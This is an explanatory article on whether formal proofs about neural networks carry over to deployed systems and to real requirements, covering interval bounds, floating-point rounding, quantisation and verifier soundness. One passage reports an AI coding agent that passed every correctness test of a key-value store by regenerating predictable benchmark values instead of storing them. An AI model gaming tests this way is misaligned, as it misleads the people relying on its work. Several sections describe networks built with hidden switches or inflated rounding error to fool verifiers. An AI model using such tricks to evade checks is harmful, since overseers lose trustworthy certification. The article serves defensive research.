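# Does a Verified Neural Network Match the Deployed System, and Does the Verified Property Match the Alignment Requirement?

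## What a proof about a neural network establishes

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system has a stated property. Engineers have long applied it to circuits and software. Since the late 2010s, a research field has developed to apply it to neural networks, the learned functions behind most current AI, hoping for guarantees that testing cannot give. A test checks one input, while a proof can cover every input in a region.

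A neural network's behaviour comes from training on examples rather than written rules, but the network still follows a precise sequence of instructions, as a program does. For that reason, *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) treats it as open to formal verification in principle.

How much such a proof contributes to safety also depends on two gaps. The representation gap is the difference between the object of the proof and the system that runs. The proof is about a theoretical network, which is a function over exact real numbers. People rely on a deployed network, which is the program that computes this function on particular hardware, and on the deployed system around it, which includes sensors, input processing, prompts, tools and filters. The specification gap is the difference between the property in the proof and the requirement it stands for. For advanced AI,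 the requirement may be that a system cause no harm, not deceive and stay under human control (an alignment requirement), which is much harder to write as a formula than the properties in most existing proofs.

### A two-neuron network and a proof about it

A feed-forward network passes numbers through a series of layers in one direction. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results, adds a constant, and applies a simple function to the total. In a ReLU network that function is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), so negative totals become zero and positive totals pass through unchanged. Training sets the weights and constants, which then stay fixed, so the whole network is one function f from a list of input numbers to a list of output numbers. For a ReLU network, the graph of f is made of flat pieces that meet at creases.

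Here is a network with one input x, two hidden neurons and one output y:

h₁ = ReLU(2x − 1),  h₂ = ReLU(1 − x),  y = h₂ − h₁

Suppose a grain store uses this network. The input x is a moisture reading rescaled to between 0 and 1. If the output y is positive, the store treats the grain as dry enough to keep. Otherwise the grain goes to a dryer. An input of 0.2 gives an output of 0.8, so the grain is stored, while an input of 0.9 gives −0.7, so the grain goes to the dryer.

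A verifier is a program that tries to prove a property of a neural network, usually one of the form "for every input satisfying P, the output satisfies Q". *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) writes this as ∀x: P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x)), where f is the network, P is a precondition on the inputs and Q is a postcondition on the outputs. The verifier looks for a counterexample, which is an input x for which P(x) is true and Q(f(x)) is false. If it shows that none exists, the property holds.

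Suppose the storekeeper knows that grain with a reading of 0.5 is dry, and wants the network to give the same answer for all readings within 0.1 of that. Then P is "x lies in [0.4, 0.6]" and Q is "y is positive". This is a simple case of local robustness, the property researchers study most, which requires every input within a small distance of a given example to get the example's class. For an image classifier, P might cover every image whose pixels each differ from those of a given photograph by at most 1/255 of the brightness scale.

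The proof carries the interval through the network, one neuron at a time:

1. Since x lies in [0.4, 0.6], 2x − 1 lies in [−0.2, 0.2]. ReLU replaces the negative values with zero, so h₁ lies in [0, 0.2].
2. Likewise 1 − x lies in [0.4, 0.6]. These values are all positive, ReLU changes nothing, and h₂ lies in [0.4, 0.6].
3. The output y = h₂ − h₁ can be no smaller than 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 and no larger than 0.6 − 0 = 0.6.

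So y lies in [0.2, 0.6], which means it is positive for all of the infinitely many readings in the interval, and the property holds. This method is called interval bound propagation, and it works the same way on large networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give the rule for a whole layer with weights W and constants b. If the layer's inputs lie between l and u, its totals lie between W⁺l + W⁻u + b and W⁺u + W⁻l + b, where W⁺ keeps only the positive weights and W⁻ only the negative ones.

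The proof covers only inputs in the interval. It doesn't cover x = 0.7, for example, where the output is −0.1. Ideally, P would therefore describe exactly the inputs that the network will receive in use, but as Cordeiro and colleagues point out, that set rarely has a precise mathematical definition. The common substitute is a collection of small regions around the training examples.

### Sound and complete verifiers

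The intervals above happen to be exact, since y falls from 0.6 to 0.2 as x goes from 0.4 to 0.6. If the output were s = h₁ + h₂ instead, the same steps would put s in [0.4, 0.8], although its true range is [0.5, 0.6]. The method treats h₁ and h₂ as if they could vary independently, but both depend on x, and they do not reach their lowest values at the same x. A verifier that relies only on these intervals can show that s is at least 0.4, but it would have to return "unknown" for the property that s is always at least 0.45, even though that property holds.

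There are two standard ways to tighten interval bounds. The first, branch and bound, splits the input interval into pieces. On [0.4, 0.5], [0.5, 0.55] and [0.55, 0.6], interval bounds give s a minimum of 0.5, 0.45 and 0.5, which is enough to prove the property. The second bounds each neuron by a straight line in x instead of a fixed number. ReLU(z) is never below z/2, so h₁ is never below x − 0.5, while h₂ equals 1 − x throughout the interval. Adding the two cancels x and gives s ≥ 0.5, the exact minimum, without splitting. Other slopes between 0 and 1 would also give valid bounds here, but weaker ones than the slope of one half. The method α-CROWN searches for good slopes automatically, and the leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines line bounds with branch and bound.

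*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines the two standards researchers use to judge a verifier, which can answer "true", "false" or "unknown". A verifier is sound if the property holds whenever it answers "true". It is complete if it answers "true" whenever the property holds. Either standard is easy to meet alone. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound but useless. A program that searches for counterexamples and answers "true" whenever it finds none is complete but unsound, because it can miss a well-hidden one. Interval bounds without splitting are sound but incomplete, as the sum s showed. Soundness is the standard that matters for safety, since an "unknown" only wastes time and a false "true" could do much more harm.

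Getting both together takes a lot of computation. Vorobyov and Ilyushin note that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. In the worst case, every neuron that can be either on or off within the region doubles the number of cases to examine, and no known method avoids this exponential growth. GPU memory is often the first limit users hit, because standard tools need a network's weights and the coefficients of its bounds to fit on a single device.

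### From the proof to a conclusion about safety

The storekeeper does not care about the sign of y. Damp grain grows mould, and the storekeeper wants the running system to sort the grain correctly. To conclude that it will do so for readings between 0.4 and 0.6, three claims have to be true:

1. The theoretical network has the property.
2. The deployed system conforms to the theoretical network in the respects that matter.
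3. The property secures the requirement.

The verifier proves only that the theoretical network has the property. Szász and colleagues prove that a verifier that is sound for that network, meaning it correctly bounds the exact real-number output, may still fail to bound the output of the program that runs.

If a converter drops the constant −1 from the first neuron while preparing the network for the store's computer, the machine computes h₁ as ReLU(2x). Its output is then 1 − 3x, which falls from −0.2 at x = 0.4 to −0.8 at x = 0.6. The machine misclassifies every reading in the interval, although the proof about the original network is still valid. The fault can also lie outside the network. If the moisture meter reads 0.2 too low, it reports 0.55 for grain that should read 0.75. The network correctly computes y = 0.35 from that input, and wet grain goes into the silo.

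A machine can conform to the verified network without matching it exactly, which is why the claim says "in the respects that matter". The proof showed that y is at least 0.2 for every reading in the interval, so any machine whose output differs from the exact value by less than 0.2 on those readings also gives a positive answer. Ordinary rounding error in a network of this size would be far smaller than that. But someone still has to show that the difference stays below 0.2, because the verifier has not.

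Even if the machine works perfectly, the verified property can be wrong. The storekeeper knew that grain at 0.5 was dry and assumed the same of everything within 0.1. Suppose that grain above 0.55 is in fact too damp to keep. At x = 0.58 the network's output is 0.26, so the grain goes into store, as the proof guarantees, and rots. Anyone who handled that grain would have put it in the other class, but a network that did so would have failed verification.

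Either gap can exist without the other. If all grain up to 0.6 is dry but the converter drops the constant, the property is right but the machine lacks it, and a better moisture threshold won't help. If the machine matches the verified network but grain above 0.55 is damp, the machine has the wrong property, and better arithmetic won't help. When both faults are present, they can hide each other. The faulty machine outputs −0.74 for damp grain at 0.58, so it happens to send that grain to the dryer, as it should.

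*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a less artificial case. An AI coding agent was asked to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves values and returns them on request. It achieved a sixfold gain and passed every correctness test, because the benchmark's values were predictable and the new program regenerated them instead of storing them. The written requirements did not state that the store must keep whatever values its clients supply, and the test conditions did not resemble real use. Krentsel and colleagues observe that fixing either problem would not have fixed the other.

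### Other names for the two gaps

Systems engineers have an older distinction that cuts across the same ground. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities from an international conference on AI safety, glosses verification as "did I build the system right?" and validation as "did I build the right system?" Verification compares a system with its specification, the full set of properties and assumptions that it should meet. Validation asks whether the specification and the finished system serve the people they are for. The claims about the network and the machine therefore belong to verification, and the claim about the requirement belongs to validation. (The glossary's sense of verification is a wide one, with room for qualitative justification as well as proof. In the literature on neural networks the word nearly always means proof.)

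More recent papers draw finer distinctions. Cordeiro and colleagues describe an implementation gap between the network description that a verifier reads, usually a file in the ONNX exchange format, and the code that runs. They also describe an embedding gap between the meaningful quantities a program uses, such as speeds and switch settings, and the lists of real numbers a network uses. Every program that uses a network therefore needs code to translate in both directions. If "no" and "yes" are encoded as 0.0 and 1.0, a verifier will typically also consider every value in between, such as 0.97, which has no meaning in the program. Cordeiro and colleagues address this with a chain of lemmas. One shows that the network has a property stated over numbers. Another shows that any network with that property, together with its translation code, solves the real problem correctly. The last shows that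 a program containing any such solution has the property its users want. Even a complete chain proves only a formal property of a program, which may not be what people need.

Krentsel and colleagues describe three gaps that apply to software in general. The model gap is the difference between the assumed conditions of use and the real ones. The requirement gap is the difference between the recorded requirements and what the responsible people want. The evaluation gap exists when a check accepts a program that violates the recorded requirements even under the assumed conditions. A sound proof closes only the evaluation gap. Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can certify that the other two are closed in an open, changing world.

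| Term | What differs from what | Corresponds to |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation gap (Cordeiro and colleagues) | The network description in the proof and the code that runs | Representation gap |
| Embedding gap (Cordeiro and colleagues) | Numbers inside the network and the things they stand for | Representation gap where the translation code is at fault; specification gap where the property over numbers misses the meaning |
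| Model gap (Krentsel and colleagues) | Assumed conditions of use and real ones | Representation gap |
| Requirement gap (Krentsel and colleagues) | Recorded requirements and what people want | Specification gap |

### What verifiers can handle now

The annual competition VNN-COMP gives the best public picture of what verification tools can do. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for thirteen tools on networks that range from 100 parameters (the weights and constants that training sets) to 138 million. Three tools settled all 186 questions about small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, with a limit of about two minutes per question. When researchers first posed these questions, some computations took days and others never finished. The winner, α,β-CROWN, also proved all 18 properties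 of VGGNet-16, the image classifier with 138 million parameters.

Parameter counts are a poor guide to difficulty, though. Some of the VGGNet-16 properties allow only one pixel to change. Two vision transformers, image classifiers built on the same principle as language models, have fewer than 80,000 parameters, yet the winner proved only 123 of their 200 robustness properties. A tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200. The benchmark's designers had filtered out most cases with counterexamples, so they warn that it may not expose an unsound verifier.

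That warning matters because a sound algorithm can have a buggy implementation. The organisers counted 94 results from the tool NeuralSAT that were incorrect or lacked a counterexample, 58 from nnenum and one from α,β-CROWN. They list none for the runner-up, Vibecheck, which its makers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. In the longer term, the organisers want tools to output their proofs so that a separate program can check them.

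No one has verified an entire frontier language model (one of the most capable current models), partly because there are so many possible inputs. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words and fragments of words), so there are about 4 × 10³⁷ possible eight-token texts. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that a sound verifier that can only query a model from outside would, in the worst case, have to try them all. Methods that use the network's internals, such as interval bounds, can cover many inputs at once, but so far only on a very small scale. The GPT-2 experiments in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) concern the model's choice of a single next token within a tiny numerical neighbourhood of one given input. Their bounds also rely on a safety multiplier that the researchers chose by experiment.

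## Exact arithmetic in the proof, rounded arithmetic in the machine

The proof about the grain store's network used exact real numbers. A computer keeps a fixed number of digits for each number, so it rounds the result of almost every operation. Because of this rounding, the deployed network can lack a property that the theoretical network has, even if the weights are right and the software has no bugs. In ordinarily trained networks, researchers have so far found such failures only at the very edge of what a verifier will accept, but in networks designed to deceive a verifier, the failures affect ordinary test images.

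### Floating-point numbers and the order of additions

Most neural networks run in floating-point arithmetic, a binary version of scientific notation. A floating-point number has a sign, a fixed number of significant binary digits (bits) and an exponent that sets the scale. The usual format for neural networks, single precision (float32), has 24 significant bits. Double precision (float64) has 53 and half precision (float16) has 11. After each addition or multiplication, the hardware rounds the result to the nearest number in the format, and in a tie it picks the one whose last bit is 0.

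In single precision, computing 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right gives 0 instead of 1. Just above 2²⁴ (16,777,216), single-precision numbers are 2 apart, because 24 binary digits are too few to represent the odd ones. The sum 2²⁴ + 1 falls exactly halfway between 2²⁴ and 2²⁴ + 2, and the tie rounds to 2²⁴ before the subtraction. Double precision has enough digits to represent 2²⁴ + 1 exactly, so it gives the correct result, 1.

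Floating-point addition is not associative, so the order in which terms are added can change the result. In single precision, (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ gives 0, while (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 gives 1. Double precision has the same problem with larger numbers, starting at 2⁵³. In everyday sums the effect is small: in double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

How far off can a long sum be? Let u be the largest relative error that one rounding can cause, which is 2⁻²⁴ (about 6 × 10⁻⁸) in single precision and 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) in half precision. For n terms added one after another, *TAO* (2025), a paper on checking floating-point network computations, derives the standard worst-case bound:

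error ≤ γ · (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|),  where γ = (n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u)

The bound grows with the number of terms and with the size of the terms rather than the size of their sum, so when large terms cancel, it can allow an error larger than the sum itself. For 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ in single precision, the bound allows an error of about 4 on a true value of 1.

For readings between 0.4 and 0.6, a similar count shows that rounding shifts the output of the grain store's network by less than 2u, or about 10⁻⁷ in single precision and 0.001 in half precision. Both are far below the proof's margin of 0.2, so a program that carries out the operations as written has the property in either format. Larger networks add hundreds or thousands of terms per neuron, over many layers, which makes the count too long to do by hand.

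Rounding can also break simple properties. In exact arithmetic, the function x / (|x| + 1), which some networks use in place of ReLU, never falls as x rises. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives a pair of inputs for which it does fall in single precision. At x = 15 the program returns 0.9375, but at x ≈ 15.000003 it returns about 0.9374999. Adding 1 to the second input takes the denominator past 16, where neighbouring floating-point numbers are twice as far apart, and the denominator rounds up by enough to lower the quotient.

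### Rounding in the verifier and rounding in the network

The verifier introduces rounding errors in its own calculations, and the deployed network introduces others when it runs. The two kinds of error need separate fixes, though people often confuse them.

A verifier that works in single precision, from left to right, computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ as 0 and wrongly confirms that the result is at most ½. The exact value is 1, so the verifier is unsound, and exact arithmetic would have prevented the mistake. A verifier with exact arithmetic correctly confirms that the sum is at least ½. But if the deployed network computes the sum in single precision from left to right, it outputs 0 and lacks that property, and better arithmetic in the verifier would not change this.

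*Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) showed that rounding inside a verifier can make its results wrong. MIPVerify turns a robustness question into an optimisation problem and passes it to a general-purpose solver. It is complete in exact arithmetic, but the solvers round. The researchers added a hidden switch to a classifier for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, so that a change well within the radius under test would alter the network's answer for any image. MIPVerify should have found all of the test images open to attack, but it returned 4.38%, the same figure as for the original network. In this case the running network behaved as the mathematics predicts, and the error was in the solver.

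A verifier can keep its own rounding errors from invalidating its results. It can compute in exact fractions, or it can round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that errors only widen its intervals. It can also write out its proof for a small separate program to check. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a checker of this kind that uses exact arithmetic, which makes it slower.

None of these fixes extends to the deployed network. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) point out that an exact solver's results hold only for a network that also runs in exact arithmetic. They knew of no deep learning library that offered exact arithmetic.

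*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tests this with a certifier that is about as trustworthy as any, since it computes in exact fractions and its makers have formally proved the program correct. The certifier relies on a Lipschitz constant L, defined so that moving the input by a distance d changes the network's margin (the lead of the winning class over a rival) by at most L·d. If the margin at x is more than L·ε for every rival class, no input within ε of x can change the answer.

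L is usually an overestimate, but its slack was not enough to absorb the rounding. For each of three single-precision image classifiers, Murray collected 30 pairs of inputs, x and x′. In each pair, the certifier guaranteed the same class for every input within ε of x, including x′, but the running network put x′ in a different class. The two inputs were only about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ apart, but each pair is a counterexample, in the deployed network, to a certificate that is correct for the theoretical one.

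### How Jia and Rinard refuted robustness claims

Jia and Rinard gave the early demonstration on trained networks with fixed weights. They trained two small image classifiers to be robust, one on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), and used MIPVerify to certify them. They then ran the same weights through five standard implementations of the networks' convolutional layers, all of which compute the same function in exact arithmetic. Two of the implementations ran on an ordinary processor and three on a graphics processor (GPU).

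The search for a refuting input had three steps:

1. They took a test image that the verifier had certified and darkened it until the verifier only just accepted it. Darkening it further, by less than one part in ten million, would have lost the certificate.
2. They used the verifier to find the weakest point in the region around the darkened image, meaning an input where the right class was barely ahead.
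3. They made 1,000 rounds of random changes, each of at most 2 × 10⁻⁷, to patches of that input and kept the changes that shrank the lead. At the end they checked whether the implementation now gave a different answer.

The search was run on 32 images from each dataset with five implementations, and it succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases, 16 on MNIST and 66 on CIFAR-10. It succeeded on 7 of the 32 MNIST images and 25 of the 32 CIFAR-10 images when the implementation used the Winograd algorithm, a GPU method that trades accuracy for speed. With a method based on plain matrix multiplication on the same GPU, it succeeded on only 1 MNIST image and 7 CIFAR-10 images.

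MIPVerify also rounds, so the experiment does not cleanly separate the solver's error from the machine's. But the number of refuted claims varied widely with the implementation, even though the weights and the verifier stayed the same. The implementation therefore affects whether a certificate is true, and a certificate that does not name one is incomplete.

CROWN, an incomplete verifier that uses line bounds, fared better. It certified 29 of the 32 original digits but none of the darkened ones, so it never certified the inputs that broke MIPVerify's claims. When Jia and Rinard chose the network as well as the input, however, they found inputs that refuted CROWN's claims on all five implementations.

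### Theoretical and practical soundness

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, in their 2025 paper on soundness, wrote the missing implementation into the verification problem itself. In the usual statement, ∀x: P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x)), they replace f with the network as it runs in a deployment environment E, which covers the number format and the order of operations. The order may change from run to run, so one input can have several possible outputs. With F_E(x) for the set of outputs that the environment can produce from x, the question becomes whether

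∀x: P(x) ⇒ (∀y ∈ F_E(x): Q(y))

A verifier has theoretical soundness if its bounds always contain the exact value f(x), even though the verifier computes in floating point. It has practical soundness if its bounds contain everything in F_E(x). Szász and colleagues prove that theoretical soundness does not guarantee practical soundness, and their proof covers the methods that current verifiers use to achieve theoretical soundness.

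A verifier's interval bounds contain the machine's results if the verifier follows the machine's order of operations in the same number format, rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. This works because rounding preserves order, so if a is at most b, then a after rounding is at most b after rounding. If the intervals contain the inputs to an addition, the interval computed for the sum therefore contains the machine's rounded sum, and the same argument extends through every layer.

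The guarantee fails when the machine's order of operations is unknown. A verifier that computes (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 in single precision never rounds, so its interval is the single point 1. That is the exact value, so the verifier is sound in theory, but a machine that computes (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ outputs 0. If the verifier had followed the machine's order, it would have placed 2²⁴ + 1 between 2²⁴ and 2²⁴ + 2, and the result between 0 and 2, an interval that contains the machine's output.

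Methods that give tighter bounds than intervals can be more vulnerable to rounding error. The line bounds on the sum s in the two-neuron network were exact because x cancelled algebraically. A machine does not cancel terms before it adds them, so a quantity that the verifier has eliminated can still cause a rounding error in the running program.

Trying every order is hopeless for large sums. There are more than 34 million ways to group just ten numbers for addition in pairs, and one neuron in an image classifier may add thousands. Szász and colleagues argue that practical soundness is a much harder computational problem than theoretical soundness. (A verifier can avoid the enumeration by using a worst-case error bound that holds for every order, at the price of looser results.)

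They made networks containing sums whose value depends on the precision or the order of the additions, and tested ten verifier configurations on them with 100 MNIST images. All ten missed the case that depended on precision and the hardest of the cases that depended on order. The same weights classified 98.11% of digits correctly in one environment and 0.11% in another.

Anyone who tested such a network on the machine it would run on would immediately notice a fall to 0.11%. A test on a different machine might miss it, and the certificate would not show it.

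### What is known about ordinary networks

Szász and colleagues and Zombori and colleagues built their networks to fail, so their examples don't show whether such failures happen by accident. Training does not normally produce sums in which enormous terms cancel. Zombori and colleagues also added random noise to every weight of an ordinary MNIST classifier. Noise of one part in ten thousand left its accuracy at 98.11%, and noise of one part in ten lowered it only to 97.88%. Single-precision rounding is a far smaller disturbance than either. But these accuracies are averages over test images, so they don't show that rounding is harmless in the worst case, which a certificate must cover.

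Murray tested the worst case by attacking every test image that the exact-arithmetic certifier had certified at the standard radius for the same three classifiers. The attack searched for a nearby image with a different class, and both images had to be real 8-bit images, with pixel values in steps of 1/255. It found none. An attack can miss such images, so this is not proof, but it is good evidence that certificates based on exact arithmetic are usually right for networks like these in single precision.

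The reason is the size of the margins. To refute a certificate, the rounding errors at the two images must together exceed both the slack with which the image passed the check and the overestimate built into L. Most test images pass with plenty of slack, and single-precision errors are very small. Success in Jia and Rinard's experiments also depended on the margin. Their random search succeeded in all 35 cases where the lead at the weak point was below 8.3 × 10⁻⁷, and the largest lead it overcame was 3.2 × 10⁻⁴.

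Manino and colleagues translated two sets of VNN-COMP competition benchmarks, containing networks for control tasks, into C programs. They then re-ran the counterexamples that verifiers had found using real-number models. For 206 of the 208 properties with counterexamples, at least one still worked in the C program. For the other two, none did. The disagreement in those two cases was harmless, since the verifiers had reported a fault that this implementation does not have.

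Low-precision formats change the picture. The rounding unit u is 8,192 times larger in half precision than in single precision, and the distances at which Murray found counterexamples grew accordingly:

| Format | Distances at which Murray found counterexamples |
|---|---|
| float64 | 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| float32 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| float16 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³ |

The standard radii for these models run from 0.141 to 0.3. In single precision, the largest distance in the table is about 70,000 times smaller than the smallest of those radii, but in half precision it is only about 16 times smaller. Murray did not repeat the search on real test images in half precision, so the results don't show how often an ordinary certificate would fail there. Many accelerators reduce the problem by multiplying 16-bit numbers and adding the products in single precision.

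The risk also depends on who supplies the weights. Murray altered the MNIST classifier so that its rounding errors grew about a millionfold while its exact-arithmetic behaviour stayed almost the same. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at the standard radius. For 24 of those, the attack now found a real image within the radius that the running network put in a different class. The same count was 204 for Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and 370 for CIFAR-10, or 7.9% of that model's certificates.

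A certifier that models only real-number arithmetic cannot distinguish the altered networks from unaltered ones. The objection therefore holds for a developer who verifies a network they trained themselves and run in single precision, but not for a regulator or customer who uses a verifier to decide whether to accept someone else's network. Such decisions are one of the main intended uses of verification.

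### Repairs and what they cost

The simplest repair is to leave a safety margin, for example by verifying a radius of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999. Jia and Rinard reject this because, without a bound on the rounding error, nobody knows how large the margin must be, and whoever designs the network can make the error larger. Zombori and colleagues suggest adding random noise of about one part in a billion to every weight before verification. With that noise, MIPVerify exposed their hidden switch on 98.3% of test images. In about half of the random draws, the noise disabled the switch completely, so they suggest that the authority could approve the noisy network in place of the original. They offer the noise only as a defence against their own attack, and they expect that giving the verifier more precision than the network would allow similar attacks.

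**Certifiers that account for rounding.** Murray's new certifier computes the safety margin that a given network needs. It cannot do so by finding a larger L, because a network in floating-point arithmetic has no Lipschitz constant. Rounding can move the output by a fixed amount however close together two inputs are. The certifier keeps L for the theoretical network and subtracts the rounding separately:

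measured margin at x − L·ε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0

E₁ bounds the effect of rounding on the margin at x, and E₂ bounds it at every other input within ε. Both are necessary because L applies only to exact values. The argument has to go from the machine's margin at x to the exact margin there, then to the exact margin at the neighbouring input, and finally to the machine's margin at that input.

To bound these errors, the certifier works through the network one layer at a time. The error after a layer is at most the error before it multiplied by the layer's maximum amplification, plus the rounding error the layer adds. The bound holds for every order of addition within a neuron's sum, so the certifier does not need the order as an input. The certifier also checks that no number grows too large for the format.

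The certifier rejected every false certificate that Murray had found, but it can also no longer issue some correct ones. The table shows the percentage of test inputs certified in single precision. In the last column, the certifier also runs the network in double precision and uses the measured difference to tighten its bounds.

| Task | Ignoring the network's rounding | Covering it, worst case | Covering it, with measurements |
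|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| EMNIST-ByClass (characters, 62 classes) | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST-Balanced (characters, 47 classes) | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |

Rounding has a larger effect on CIFAR-10 than on the other datasets because rounding error grows with the magnitude of the input. The magnitude of CIFAR-10 images is 207 times the radius under test, compared with 35 times for EMNIST-ByClass. Network size doesn't explain the difference, since both networks have the same architecture.

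Certification takes 2 to 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop, after a one-off calculation of at most about three minutes per network. Murray found only one other public tool for the same job at this scale, ERAN, and it did much worse in its single-precision mode. On four of the five image tasks, at most 0.02% of test images were both correctly classified and certified by ERAN.

Murray's certifier, however, certifies nothing in half precision. The worst-case bound becomes useless once the number of terms times the unit roundoff u reaches 1, and for a neuron with 3,072 inputs, as in the first layer of the CIFAR-10 network, that product is 1.5. The method currently covers only fully connected ReLU networks under standard floating-point rules, not fused operations or specialised hardware routines. Murray proved the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the certifier is an unverified Python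 program.

If the machine always adds in the same known order, interval bounds computed in that order have practical soundness. Cordeiro and colleagues write that parallel execution always makes results vary, which would rule out a fixed order on a GPU. But *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that on Nvidia's GPUs, the hardware fixes the order within the smallest blocks of a matrix multiplication and software fixes it above that level, so the software and the input shapes together determine the whole order. The exception is routines with atomic additions, where parallel threads add their results to a shared total as they finish, so the order depends on scheduling and changes between runs.

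A developer can therefore get a repeatable order by avoiding such routines. The verifier also needs this order, but the ONNX files that verifiers read do not record it. The resulting certificate is valid for one implementation only. A new library version, a different GPU or a differently shaped batch of inputs may change the order, and someone would then have to verify the network again.

**Integer arithmetic.** Integer addition is associative as long as no total overflows, so the order of additions doesn't affect the result. Jia and Rinard describe a way to get the same benefit on floating-point hardware. If the weights and the values between layers are restricted so that every exact result is a multiple of some step, and the machine's error is always less than half a step, then rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact result. Binarised networks are the extreme case, since their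 weights and internal values take only two values each. Some verifiers for these networks are both sound and complete for the network as it runs.

Restricting the network in this way may make it less accurate. Cordeiro and colleagues add that integer networks need fundamentally different verifiers from those built for real numbers. The proof also has to be about the integer network itself, because quantisation, the conversion of a trained network to a coarser number format, produces a different function.

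**Verifying the program code.** The most direct fix is to prove the property of the program itself, including its rounding, instead of the theoretical network. General-purpose software verifiers can reason about floating-point operations in C. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 small programs whose correct verdicts were known, ranging from single functions to whole networks of up to 170,000 parameters. With 15 minutes per program, the tools on average gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs, a wrong one on 3%, and no verdict on the rest.

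CBMC gave the most correct verdicts, 371, but also gave 121 wrong ones, all false alarms. PeSCo made the more dangerous mistake: it classified ten faulty programs as safe. ESBMC made no errors but solved only 162 programs. The average tool was right 42% of the time on single layers with at most ten inputs, and at most 3% of the time on the VNN-COMP networks, which have 64 to 512 neurons.

The 2025 version of ESBMC solved 231 of the programs but got ten wrong. The 2026 version again got none wrong but solved only 114. Manino and colleagues plan to add line bounds and branch-and-bound, the methods behind the leading network verifiers, to tools that handle floating-point code. Even a successful proof of this kind would cover only the C source code, which a compiler still has to turn into the instructions the machine runs.

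## Conversion, compilation and serving of the checked model

Developers rarely run a network in the form they trained. They export it to an exchange format, often round its weights to fewer bits, and compile it for particular hardware. If it is a language model, they then deploy it in a service with a sampler, a system prompt, tools, filters and a router that divides requests among servers. Most of these steps can introduce rounding error, but larger changes are also possible, such as a mistranslated operation or a request that reaches the wrong machine. Proofs that a step preserves behaviour exist only for parts of this process, and mostly for small networks. For the rest, developers compare outputs on sample inputs.

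### Export to a common format

In a training framework such as PyTorch, a model is a Python program and a file of weights. Most verifiers instead read an ONNX file, which represents the network's operations and weights as a graph. The user wants to know whether a property holds for the trained network f, but as Cordeiro and colleagues point out, the verifier checks whether it holds for f*, the result of translating f to ONNX.

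Proving that f and f* agree requires a precise definition of f*, but ONNX has no formal semantics, meaning no mathematical definition of what each operation computes. Cordeiro and colleagues found that the documentation described convolution, the main operation in many image classifiers, in one sentence, which said roughly that the operator takes an input and a filter and computes the output. For the details of several operations, it referred readers to NumPy, PyTorch or TensorFlow. A verifier and a runtime could therefore compute different functions even if the programmers of both followed the ONNX documentation faithfully.

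Cordeiro and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that VNN-LIB, the usual language for properties, could refer to only one network at a time. A user therefore could not use it to state that a network gives similar outputs before and after conversion. Researchers study this property under the name equivalence. One version requires the two networks' outputs to differ by at most ε, and another requires the same predicted class. In practice, developers usually run the original and converted networks on sample inputs and compare the results.

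### Quantisation

Quantisation stores a network's weights, and often the values passed between its layers, as small integers with a shared scale. With a scale of ¼, the integer −7 stands for −1.75. Eight-bit weights take a quarter of the memory of single-precision ones, and integer arithmetic can run on simpler hardware than floating-point arithmetic.

Suppose the grain store replaces its network with a single neuron, y = 1.02 − 1.65x, and again wants y to be positive for every reading x between 0.4 and 0.6. Since y falls as x rises, its lowest value is 0.03, at x = 0.6, so the property holds. The table shows the effect of rounding the constant and the weight to signed numbers of three, four and five bits while keeping everything else exact.

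| Format | Constant | Weight | y at x = 0.5 | y at x = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real numbers | 1.02 | −1.65 | 0.195 | 0.03 |
| 3 bits (steps of ½) | 1 | −1.5 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| 4 bits (steps of ¼) | 1 | −1.75 | 0.125 | −0.05 |
| 5 bits (steps of ⅛) | 1 | −1.625 | 0.1875 | 0.025 |

The property holds with three bits, fails with four and holds again with five. Four bits give a finer grid than three, but the result depends on which way the weight moves. With three bits the weight becomes −1.5 and the output falls more slowly than before, while with four it becomes −1.75 and the output falls faster. A test at 0.5, the only reading the storekeeper knew to be dry, passes in every format.

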